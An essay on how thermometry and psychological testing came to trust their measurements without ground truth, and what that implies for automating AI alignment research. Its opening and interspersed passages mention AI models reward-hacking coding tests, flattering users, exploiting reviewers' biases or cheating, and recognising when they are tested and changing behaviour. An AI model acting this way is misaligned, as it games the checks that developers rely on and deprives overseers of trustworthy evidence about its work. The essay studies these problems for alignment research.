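# How scientific fields come to trust their measurements, and what this means for automating AI alignment research

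## Why automated research needs a trustworthy measure of success

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and then from further training that rewards some responses over others. This training can reward behavior that developers did not intend. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to pass the tests without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that learns from users' approval may flatter them. Alignment researchers try to detect, explain and prevent such failures, and many worry most about future systems whose mistakes people could no longer spot or undo.

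Until recently people did nearly all of this work. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 the company's Claude models came to write almost all of the research code and do most of the reading of transcripts. An automated researcher is an AI agent that goes further, proposing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a team of these agents to work on an open alignment problem, where they outperformed human researchers. Conveniently, a computer could score every attempt. Wen and colleagues call such a task outcome-gradable, and say that most of today's alignment research isn't like this.

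The main argument for automation is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith fears that AI labour will accelerate the building of more powerful systems while the work of making them safe still waits for "slow, scarce humans". But he also explains why automation depends on evaluation. If developers can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI directly on those judgments, or at least proceed by trial and error. If they can't, the AI may learn to exploit reviewers' biases or to cheat, or it may produce work that reviewers don't know how to judge. Human scientists can't fully check each other's work either, but they usually have good grounds for believing that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. Those grounds are weaker with an AI, so developers have to rely more on checking the work itself.

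### What a bathroom scale can get wrong

A few terms from the study of measurement will come up constantly, and a bathroom scale is enough to explain them.

Suppose a woman who weighs 70 kg steps on a scale and it reads 73. Her weight is the *target*, the thing she wants to know. The scale can't measure it directly. Her weight moves a spring inside the scale, and the distance the spring moves is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the target. (Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of finding a temperature from the volume of a column of mercury.) The number on the display is her *metric* if she gets it by a fixed procedure, say barefoot on a hard floor before breakfast, and uses it to judge whether her diet is succeeding.

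She steps off and on ten times, and the scale reads 73 every time. It therefore has high *reliability*, meaning that repeated measurements under the same conditions give the same result. Its *validity*, or how well it measures what its maker claims it measures, is worse because every reading is 3 kg too high. She can't discover this by weighing herself again. She needs *ground truth*, a correct answer that she knows independently of the scale. For example, she could weigh a 20 kg gym plate and find the error when the display shows 23.

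Whether the error matters depends on what she uses the number for. If the reading falls from 73 to 71 kg, she has still lost two kilos, so the scale is good enough for following a diet. But it would mislead her about whether a ladder with a 72 kg limit can hold her. Alignment researchers want to know both whether a technique made a model behave better and whether the model is safe enough to release, and a metric that is good enough to show improvement may still not be good enough for deciding on release.

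Alignment researchers mostly lack known correct answers to check their measurements against. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described his problem as judging answers to hard questions without access to the ground truth, which is "out there somewhere" while researchers rely on proxies for it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike discussed the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks in a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. At the crisp end, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Crisp tasks include proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about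 whether they have been done well.

A fuzzy task can be easy. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the rule they used. Bowkis and colleagues worry only about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research is full of them. They also find fuzzy decisions inside jobs that look crisp. For example, an agent told to probe a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret what the model did.

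*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals, also measured how often safety researchers agree with each other. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. Before any discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals for a question preferred the same one 53% of the time, about what chance would give. The researchers then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. After that, judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence matched those of people outside the conversation 68% of the time. Agreement was only between 42% and 59% for less confident judgements after discussion and for all judgements before it, so discussion alone did little to raise agreement.

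Some of this disagreement probably arises because the proposals are similar in quality. When Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, estimated agreement rose to 77%. This suggests that experienced people can recognise a clear difference but can't reliably judge every pair of ideas that an automated researcher might have to choose between.

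Tests of AI systems tend to leave out fuzzy work because it is hard to grade. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many benchmark tasks let a model improve step by step against a score, and that these tasks also make good training material, so benchmark results overstate what models can do elsewhere. The evidence is anecdotal (models seem to do worse when people grade by hand), but it is a reason not to infer skill at alignment research from high scores in programming.

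### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith divides research up differently, by asking how people check it.

The easiest work to check is what he calls "number go up", in which researchers have a precise metric and check whether it improved. Some alignment work has this form. For example, a team might try to make a model reward-hack less often on a given set of coding problems, and count how often it still does.

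In normal science, other scientists judge a result by asking whether the experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what the interpretation predicts, rather than relying on a single number. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, such as Betley and colleagues' 2025 finding that language models became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A sceptic can repeat that training with different code and check whether the models still become misaligned.

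Conceptual research is work that people have to evaluate by thinking and arguing about it, before any experiment or proof can help them. Carlsmith's examples from alignment include the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, as a way of supervising systems on questions the judge could not answer alone. Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how people can check it, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also stop counting as conceptual research when experiments become possible. As models improved, researchers became able to run experiments on ideas about oversight and deception that had once been pure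 theory.

Mathematics belongs with normal science in this scheme because mathematicians are good at checking proofs. AI has also gone furthest in mathematics, where a theorem stays proved once it has been proved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people working closely with them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

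Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science and much less so about conceptual research, where he sees a poor human record, with philosophers and futurists disagreeing for decades. His distinction also makes fuzzy judgements less worrying, since a field can tolerate them if something outside the researchers' heads corrects the mistakes. Biologists make fuzzy judgements all the time, and biology still advances because a bad judgement sooner or later conflicts with the data.

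The sources disagree about how much correction alignment researchers can expect. Carlsmith thinks the experimental side of the field is unusually well placed, since its researchers can inspect the internals of the models they study and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that these experiments still use proxies. Somebody has to judge what a result on a small or deliberately flawed model implies for the powerful one that a company wants to release, and a mistake in that judgement may not be discovered until after the release. Both points seem right. Fast experiments will correct many errors about what a given model does in a given test, but they do much less to correct errors about what the result implies for a more powerful model.

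### Alice and the architecture researchers

Other parts of machine learning do not have this problem, or can make progress despite it. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks gives the example of researchers who design architectures, the internal layouts of neural networks. They try to reach the lowest perplexity they can with a given amount of computing, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A new design is better if it predicts better with the same amount of computing. Marks concedes that perplexity is not quite the real goal, which might be something like learning rich representations efficiently. But the field trusts the metric so much that treating it as the goal does little harm.

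Marks then imagines an alignment researcher, Alice, trying to explain her job to Bob. She says she wants AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend. Bob asks whether she means protecting them against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to break its rules. Alice says that is related, but she wouldn't call it alignment herself. Bob then asks whether she means making models helpful and harmless. She says current training mostly manages that, though models still sometimes reward-hack and flatter. Bob concludes that her job is to fix those two problems, but Alice regards them as test cases for a more general solution. A fix for reward hacking that left the flattery in place would be good, but she would need to know how it worked to judge whether it was real progress.

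None of Alice's answers is foolish, but she can't give Bob a rule that would let them agree, a month later, on whether her work had succeeded. Marks thinks the whole field suffers from this problem. Newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can show which lines of research deserve more investment, and a few senior people end up relying on their own conflicting opinions. Researchers may not find out whether a project succeeded until the paper is out and they see how readers receive it. Human researchers can get by this way, picking up a sense of what matters from colleagues over the years, but an agent that finishes dozens of experiments in a night needs some way to tell which of them to build on. Marks proposes giving one branch of alignment its own numerical measure of success, an idea that Richard Ngo strongly disputed.

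In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) explains why alignment researchers may find it harder than neighbouring fields to pick a metric. Plenty of fuzzy tasks have consequences that people can measure later. Nobody can judge in isolation whether a document on company culture is well written, but profits may eventually show it, and a good idea for making models more capable eventually raises benchmark scores. Griffin imagines three ways to train an AI to make money: let it trade with pretend funds, let it trade with real ones, or have it raise the value of an actual company by any legal means. Each is closer to the true target than the one before, and riskier, but even with the company, a reckless developer could fail a few times and learn from it. The equally direct test of alignment would be to release a system far more capable than any human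 and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it does, there may be nobody able to adjust the training. The safer tests all rely on proxies, and researchers don't know how well those proxies track the target.

Leike is more hopeful, though he calls automated alignment research a "hard fuzzy task" and reports that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite spending a good part of the year on them. He thinks some areas of alignment already have a usable metric, and that for others researchers could write a scoring guide and refine it until it was difficult to cheat. That may work, but researchers would still need a way to check that the guide rewards the right thing, just as they would need a known weight, such as a gym plate, to check a bathroom scale.

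Scientists have had to develop measurements before without a trusted standard to check them against. The people who built the first thermometers had no known temperatures to test them against, and psychologists still cannot directly observe the traits they try to measure. Several fields nevertheless developed measurements that their members trust, though some took a long time and made serious mistakes along the way. When could alignment research have success criteria that people can verify, and what can AI usefully do until then?

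## Building a scale with nothing to check it against: the thermometer

A glass thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded. To get a temperature from it, its maker needs a rule that converts expansion into degrees, but nobody can test that rule without already knowing some temperatures. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, describes the general problem. Scientists want to infer a quantity X that they can't observe from a quantity Y that they can, which requires a law, X = f(Y). To discover or test that law by experiment, they would need to know the values of both X and Y, but they don't yet have a way to measure X.

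Thermometer makers never had an independently known temperature to check their instruments against. Even so, by the 1850s physicists had a temperature scale they trusted to a fraction of a degree. They got there through partial solutions, each of which left some of the circularity in place.

### Fixed points

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers all worked to private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". They lacked fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature and so let makers in London and Paris put the same marks on their instruments. The NYU slides list some of the many candidates: the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. According to *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale*,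 around 30 temperature scales existed by the middle of the eighteenth century.

To choose between the candidates, people had to judge whether an event was always equally hot before they had a thermometer. They began with touch and moved on to the thermoscope, a tube of fluid with no numbers on it. If the fluid returns to the same height every time ice melts, melting ice is a promising fixed point. People first trusted thermoscopes because they roughly agreed with touch, then used them to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, a bowl of lukewarm water will then feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the fluid in a thermoscope stands at the same height anywhere in the bowl.

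Most makers settled on melting ice and boiling water as their fixed points, but the boiling point was hard to standardize. In 1776 the Royal Society of London set up a committee on the problem. *The Report of the Committee appointed by the Royal Society* (1777) notes that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit apart. Some of the difference came from air pressure, so the committee specified a standard barometer reading of 29.8 inches. How the water boiled also mattered. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a 1750s thermometer by George Adams, instrument maker to George III, that marks two boiling points, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently".

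The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, a member of the committee, had already tried to find the true boiling point by removing the air dissolved in the water, which he thought made it bubble too early. According to the University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling*, he shook a flask for four weeks to remove the air, putting it down only to sleep, do business in town or do things that took both hands. His purified water reached 112.2°C and then exploded into steam. Later the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Chang repeated some of these experiments in 2004 and 2007. He easily found differences of 3°C between vessels, and water without dissolved air reached 108 or 109°C before it burst into steam.

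The modern explanation is that vapour bubbles need somewhere to start, such as a pocket of air or a rough spot on the vessel. De Luc had removed the impurities that made ordinary water boil predictably.

Henry Cavendish, who chaired the committee, proposed hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water. He argued that a rising bubble can't stay hotter than the boiling point, because the water around it evaporates and takes up the extra heat. De Luc objected that steam and water mix so thoroughly on the way up that each should affect the other's temperature. Cavendish could not calculate whether the cooling was fast enough. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* recounts that the committee recommended steam anyway, because the readings were steadier, and left the theory unsettled. Stronger evidence came 65 years later, when François Marcet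 heated water to over 105°C and found the steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100.

Even then nobody fully understood why the method worked. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken showed that steam can cool below the supposedly fixed steam point without condensing if the air contains no dust. The point had seemed fixed partly because air is nearly always dusty and no one had thought to filter it.

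Scientists can use a reference point long before they can explain it, as long as they can describe the conditions under which it stays constant. But it may also depend on a condition they have never varied. Similarly, an alignment test that gives steady results on today's models could depend on something those models happen to share.

### Mixing hot and cold water

After marking two fixed points, a thermometer maker still has to divide the space between them. A maker who divides it equally is assuming that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, but not all liquids do. When a mercury thermometer reads 25°C, an alcohol thermometer with the same fixed points reads 22°C and a water thermometer reads 5°C. When mercury reads 50°C, the other two read 44°C and 26°C. (Water does especially badly because it shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to 4°C.) Each thermometer may give consistent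 readings, and each is right at 0°C and 100°C, so neither repeating the measurement nor checking the fixed points can show which is wrong in between.

Some thinkers concluded that no fact made one thermometer liquid the right choice. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes the view of the physicist Ernst Mach, who held that no liquid expands more evenly than another until people choose one as the standard, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no meaning before the choice. Percy Bridgman went further in 1927 and defined quantities by the operations that measure them, so that, strictly speaking, a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer would measure different things. De Luc, by contrast, thought there was a real temperature and that he could find out which liquid tracked it.

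He did so by making temperatures that he could calculate. If equal weights of water at the freezing and boiling points go into a well-insulated vessel, the mixture should end up halfway between them. In general, a weight m₁ of water at temperature T₁ and a weight m₂ at T₂ should settle at

T = (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

By changing the proportions of the mixture, De Luc could produce any temperature he liked and use it as a reference to check how far off a thermometer was.

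De Luc published the results in 1772, using a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, thyme oil 37.0, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc was delighted with mercury, although its results weren't perfect. Mercury fell by 5.3 degrees when cooled by five degrees just below the boiling point, but by only 4.6 when cooled by five degrees just above freezing.

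The calculation puts the mixture halfway by assuming that water's specific heat is constant, meaning that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot. To check that, De Luc would have needed a thermometer he could already trust.

John Dalton pressed the objection in 1808. Like most of his contemporaries, he thought heat was a fluid called caloric. He noted that hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix. On his theory, the shrinking reduced the water's capacity for heat, so the same amount of caloric made the mixture hotter than De Luc had calculated. He wrote that mixing water was of little use for finding the true middle temperature until somebody settled whether specific heat was constant. René-Just Haüy, who held a rival version of the caloric theory, had argued in 1803 that the mixtures were colder than De Luc thought.

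The dispute mattered because the best thermometer depended on who was right. If the mixture that De Luc put at 40 was really at 37, thyme oil was exactly right and mercury read too high. For the water thermometer's 19.2 to be correct, water would have to take up more than three times as much heat per degree, on average, below that temperature as above it. For thyme oil to be correct, the difference would have to be only about 16%, and for mercury about 7%. De Luc's mixtures therefore gave good grounds for rejecting water as a thermometer liquid, but they couldn't decide between mercury and its closer rivals, because the assumption behind them was no more secure than the differences they were meant to detect.

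Others hoped that theory would pick out the right substance. Gay-Lussac and Dalton both reported in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction when they warm by the same amount. Earlier experimenters had got widely varying figures, which Gay-Lussac traced to water left in the apparatus (Rudnyi, 2025, *The Problem of Coordination*). The agreement between gases suggested that a gas responds only to temperature. But as Chang points out, the volume of a gas could depend on temperature alone and still not increase linearly with it. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive the linear relationship from the forces between particles of caloric. Physicists later abandoned caloric, so a temperature scale based on Laplace's argument would have lost its support.

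### Regnault's test

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without trying to show that any thermometer gave the true temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must agree with each other in the same circumstances. He called this requirement comparability, and he could test it without knowing any true temperatures. It is stricter than reliability, because a mercury thermometer may repeat its own readings perfectly and still differ from another mercury thermometer.

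Regnault varied features of the instruments that should have made no difference. He built mercury thermometers from several kinds of glass, set them all to agree at 0 and 100°C, and compared them at higher temperatures with a thermometer filled with air. His 1847 results include these readings:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
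| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In the bottom row of the table, the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees, so at least one must be wrong, whatever the true temperature is. The glass affects the reading because the bulb expands along with the mercury, and a user sees the difference between the two expansions. The glass matters less in an air thermometer because air expands much more than mercury.

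The air thermometers did far better. Regnault filled two of them to different densities, with pressures at 0°C of about 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury, and heated them to about 340°C. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C from then on.

This argument leaves much less to dispute than De Luc's. When a thermometer failed De Luc's test, its defender could blame the liquid, the assumption about specific heat, or heat that had leaked out of the vessel. The physicist Pierre Duhem later argued that experiments in general test a group of hypotheses together, so you can't tell from a bad result which one to drop. Regnault couldn't escape this problem completely, but he removed nearly every assumption about heat. He still assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and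 thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove it. People accept it because they can't make sense of a real physical quantity that violates it.

Regnault relied on the mercury thermometers he was about to discredit. His air thermometers had thin connecting tubes, and he used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in those tubes. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held little air, that they stayed in a range where mercury and air thermometers roughly agree, and that the test was whether the final readings matched, however Regnault had obtained them.

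### When instruments agree and are still wrong

Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than mercury ones, but not that they were correct, as Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. If air expands unevenly with temperature, every air thermometer has the same error, and they still agree with one another. Similarly, if a factory fits the same badly designed spring to every bathroom scale, the scales will all show 73 kg for a woman who weighs 70 kg.

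The test could also have been inconclusive. Mercury thermometers might all have agreed with each other, and air thermometers too, while the two types differed. Or neither type might have passed. The NYU slides raise both possibilities, and in either case physicists could not have used comparability to choose between the two types. Gas thermometers came fairly close to the first problem. When the air thermometer read about 320°C, one filled with sulphur dioxide read almost three degrees lower.

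Agreement between instruments is better evidence when they work in different ways, because they are then less likely to share an error. Measurements of mercury's freezing point are an example. In the 1730s the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F in Siberia, not knowing that the mercury in his thermometer had frozen and shrunk, so it no longer measured the cold. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when it is warmed or cooled. He had calibrated the thermocouple against an air thermometer. It gave −40.5°C (about −41°F), and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. A wrong assumption about how alcohol expands would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer as a wrong assumption about how the current varies with temperature.

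At the hot end of the scale, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 5,237 degrees for the melting point of gold. Other people used melting ice, expanding platinum and heated air, and got figures between roughly 1,300 and 2,600. Chang argues that none of these methods was better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they loosely agreed with each other. The modern value is about 1,945°F, which is within their range and far below Wedgwood's figure.

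Philosophers disagree about what such agreement proves. Chang holds that scientists can judge progress only by qualities such as precision, consistency and scope, because they have no separate access to the truth to check their results against. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, replies that agreement between methods with different theoretical assumptions is evidence of something real. His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan obtained nearly the same value from the electric charge on oil drops, in an experiment where that jiggling was only a nuisance. Isaac thinks the shared number would stand for a stable feature of the world even if scientists later changed their account of that feature.

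Isaac's argument is persuasive when the methods are independent, but much less so when they aren't. Two AI graders built on the same language model may agree because they share that model, just as two temperature scales based on Wedgwood's clay would have agreed because they shared the clay.

### Kelvin's scale

In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, assessed Regnault's work in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*. He considered the practical side of thermometry as good as anyone could wish, but wrote that a scale that depended on air was still, strictly, "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any substance.

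Thomson based his scale on the French engineer Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines. Carnot imagined a perfect engine that takes heat from a hot body, delivers heat to a cold one and does work on the way, losing nothing to friction or leaks. The work it gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether it runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed to define a degree so that a unit of heat passing down through one degree would yield the same work anywhere on the scale.

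No one could build a perfect engine, so Thomson used Regnault's measurements of steam to calculate how one would behave. The new scale matched the air thermometer at 0 and 100 by design, but an air thermometer reading of 20 corresponded to 22.2 on the new scale, and a reading of 200 to 180.4.

Then the theory changed. Carnot had treated heat as water turning a mill wheel, with as much flowing out at the bottom as went in at the top. James Joule persuaded Thomson that an engine converts some of its heat into work, so less comes out than goes in. In 1854 Thomson gave a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

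T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat from the hot body and passes 300 to the cold one, the hot body's temperature is four-thirds of the cold one's. Celsius temperatures can't express this ratio because the scale's zero is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, 60°C isn't twice as hot as 30°C. The size of the degree is still a choice. A perfect engine working between the boiling and freezing points of water takes in about 1.366 units of heat for each unit it gives out, so the boiling temperature is about 1.366 times the freezing temperature. If we put 100 degrees between the two, those 100 degrees are 0.366 of the freezing temperature, which places freezing at 100/0.366, or about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

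Both of Thomson's definitions are independent of any substance and put bodies in the same order from cold to hot, but they space the degrees differently. Joule had suggested a form that would keep the new scale close to the air thermometer, and Thomson adopted it partly for convenience. The new scale differs from the air thermometer by less than half a degree between 0 and 300°C, so physicists could adopt a theoretical definition of temperature and keep nearly the same numbers.

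The NYU slides explain how Thomson and Joule connected this definition to real instruments. An ideal gas thermometer would show absolute temperature exactly if all the heat the gas absorbs when it expands at a constant temperature turns into work. Real gases fall a little short of this. To find out by how much, Joule and Thomson forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, but a real one usually comes out slightly cooler. They used this cooling to work out a correction for the thermometer.

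### Starting from an imperfect standard

That correction brought the circle back. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier worked with a gas law of the form pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, and φ is the small amount by which a real gas departs from an ideal one. The experiments gave, for air,

φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. A physicist needs φ to find the true temperature T, but T also appears in the formula for φ.

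The solution is to put the uncorrected air-thermometer reading into the formula, calculate φ, use it to correct the reading, and then put the corrected reading back in. A rough reading is accurate enough for calculating the correction because φ is only about 0.1% at the melting point of ice and less at higher temperatures. At 100°C, an error of half a degree in the starting temperature changes the corrected temperature by less than a thousandth of a degree.

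Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration, in which people start from a standard they know is imperfect and use what they learn with it to improve the standard. Daniel Fahrenheit faced a simpler case when he wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids but found that the vessel's own temperature affected the result. The vessel needed to start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what he was trying to measure. In the NYU slides, Chang suggests starting the vessel at a guessed temperature, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating.

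An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 40 degrees, and warming the vessel by one degree takes a tenth as much heat as warming the fluids by one degree. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture settles at 40.9. If the vessel then starts at 40.9, the next mixture settles at 40.08, and starting the vessel at 40.08 brings the one after that to 40.01. Each round divides the error by eleven, and the experimenter can see the readings converge without knowing the final value beforehand.

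Iterative correction can fail in two ways. First, the corrections may not shrink, as happens with some numerical methods when the first guess is bad, so physicists had to check that they did for each gas they used. Second, the readings may settle on the wrong value. Fahrenheit's procedure removes the error that comes from the vessel, but if his thermometer reads two degrees high, his reading for the mixture will settle two degrees high as well. To find that error he would need a different instrument. Physicists therefore needed independent measurements as well as iteration, because repetition alone would only have made them more certain of any errors their thermometers shared.

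Tal uses this history to argue that standards are not mere conventions. Physicists chose air after experiments had shown that it gave more reproducible results than the alternatives, and those experiments could have come out differently.

### What thermometer makers had in their favour

Much of this depended on being able to try again. Regnault could reheat his baths as often as he liked, and a bad reading set him back only an afternoon. Anyone who doubted the experiments could repeat them, as Chang did when he boiled airless water in a London laboratory more than two centuries after De Luc. Alignment researchers can rerun many of their tests just as easily, but they can't take back the release of a dangerous model and try again.

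Physicists also had instruments that failed for different reasons. Alcohol, air and a pair of metals have little in common except that they all respond to heat, so when thermometers made from them gave the same reading, there was a decent chance that heat was the reason. If mercury thermometers had been the only kind, someone could have shown that they were unreliable at high temperatures by comparing ones made from enough kinds of glass, but would have had nothing better to replace them with.

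Perhaps the greatest advantage was that the temperature of water or steam did not depend on what an experimenter such as Cavendish hoped to find. A thermometer does disturb what it touches, since a warm bulb will heat a cup of cold water a little, but the disturbance follows the same physical laws as everything else, and an experimenter can correct for it. A language model, by contrast, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, and people filling in a questionnaire can shade their answers towards what they think the researcher wants.

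With people, it is also hard to decide what to measure. Tal doubts that questionnaires on well-being or quality of life can be standardised through the kind of iteration that worked for temperature, because deciding what belongs in a good life is partly an ethical question, and asking everyone the same questions in the same way may not be the best way to find out how they are.

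## Measuring a hidden trait: psychological tests

Psychologists can't observe a person's anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer it from what she does, such as which boxes she ticks or which questions she gets right. In *The experimental psychology behind coordination*, Padovani (2026) describes justifying this inference as a problem closely analogous to the one thermometer makers faced. Thermometer makers could at least check their instruments against melting ice, but psychologists have no person whose intelligence they know in advance, so they began by looking for tests that agreed with each other.

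### Spearman's schoolchildren

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He wanted to know whether cleverer people also have sharper senses. He tested how well 24 children at a village school could tell apart similar sounds, weights and shades. To gauge their intelligence, he had a teacher rank them on cleverness at school work and the oldest child rank the others on "sharpness and common sense out of school". The second-oldest came in as the oldest left the house and gave a separate ranking. Neither child knew beforehand what Spearman wanted.

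Spearman compared the rankings by calculating correlations. A correlation is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. All nine correlations between an intelligence ranking and a sensory test were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

He thought the true relationship was stronger, because errors in two rankings hide part of the relationship between them. If he knew how well repeated measurements of the same thing agreed, he could correct for the errors:

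true correlation = observed correlation / √(agreement within one set × agreement within the other).

He tried the formula on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman each fired several rounds at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, but neither was a perfect shot. His rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and hers at 0.36. The formula gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is right, because they had aimed at the same bands.

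In the village school, the intelligence rankings correlated with each other at 0.55 and the sensory tests at 0.25, so the correction raised the correlation between the two traits from 0.38 to slightly more than 1. Spearman concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common. Data from 24 children was thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected figure would have been 0.87.

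He had better evidence from a preparatory school, where he could use examination results. Suppose school subjects are related only because they all draw on one ability. Then the correlation between French and classics should equal French's correlation with that ability multiplied by classics' correlation with it. Replacing classics with mathematics changes only one of the two numbers, so classics should beat mathematics by the same ratio whichever subject we compare them with. Spearman's figures come fairly close to this:

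| | Correlation with classics | Correlation with mathematics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Telling pitches apart | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.47 |

Pitch fits the pattern less well than the others, and the figures for pitch and music come from only 22 boys. Still, Spearman thought the pattern was far too regular to be due to chance. He inferred that all these activities draw, to different degrees, on a "General Intelligence", which later psychologists called the general factor.

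The correlations can't show what the factor is, and Spearman left that question for later. He allowed that it might be a "group of Functions" rather than a single one. A boy who does well in both Latin and algebra may have a single powerful ability, or he may have a good memory, patience and parents who make him do his homework. If each subject draws on a large enough mixture of such things, the subjects will correlate much as they would if a single ability were responsible.

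### Testing the theory around a test

By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists usually validated a test by comparing it with some outside criterion, such as later job performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that this works only if people accept the criterion. An employer needn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, as long as their scores on a block test predict something he does care about. But if a psychologist validates a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, the ratings are no more a ground truth than the test is. The psychiatrist may have rated an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient straightened a desk blotter.

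Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for such cases. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists assume people have and that should show up in their test scores. To validate a test, psychologists work out what else should be true if it measures the construct, then check whether those things are true.

In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. More studies then find that high scorers seem tense to their fraternity brothers and think less efficiently after painful electric shocks. Patients with anxiety disorders score higher than people without a diagnosis. The test hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. None of these findings would be enough alone,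 but together they fit a theory of anxiety and not one of ambition.

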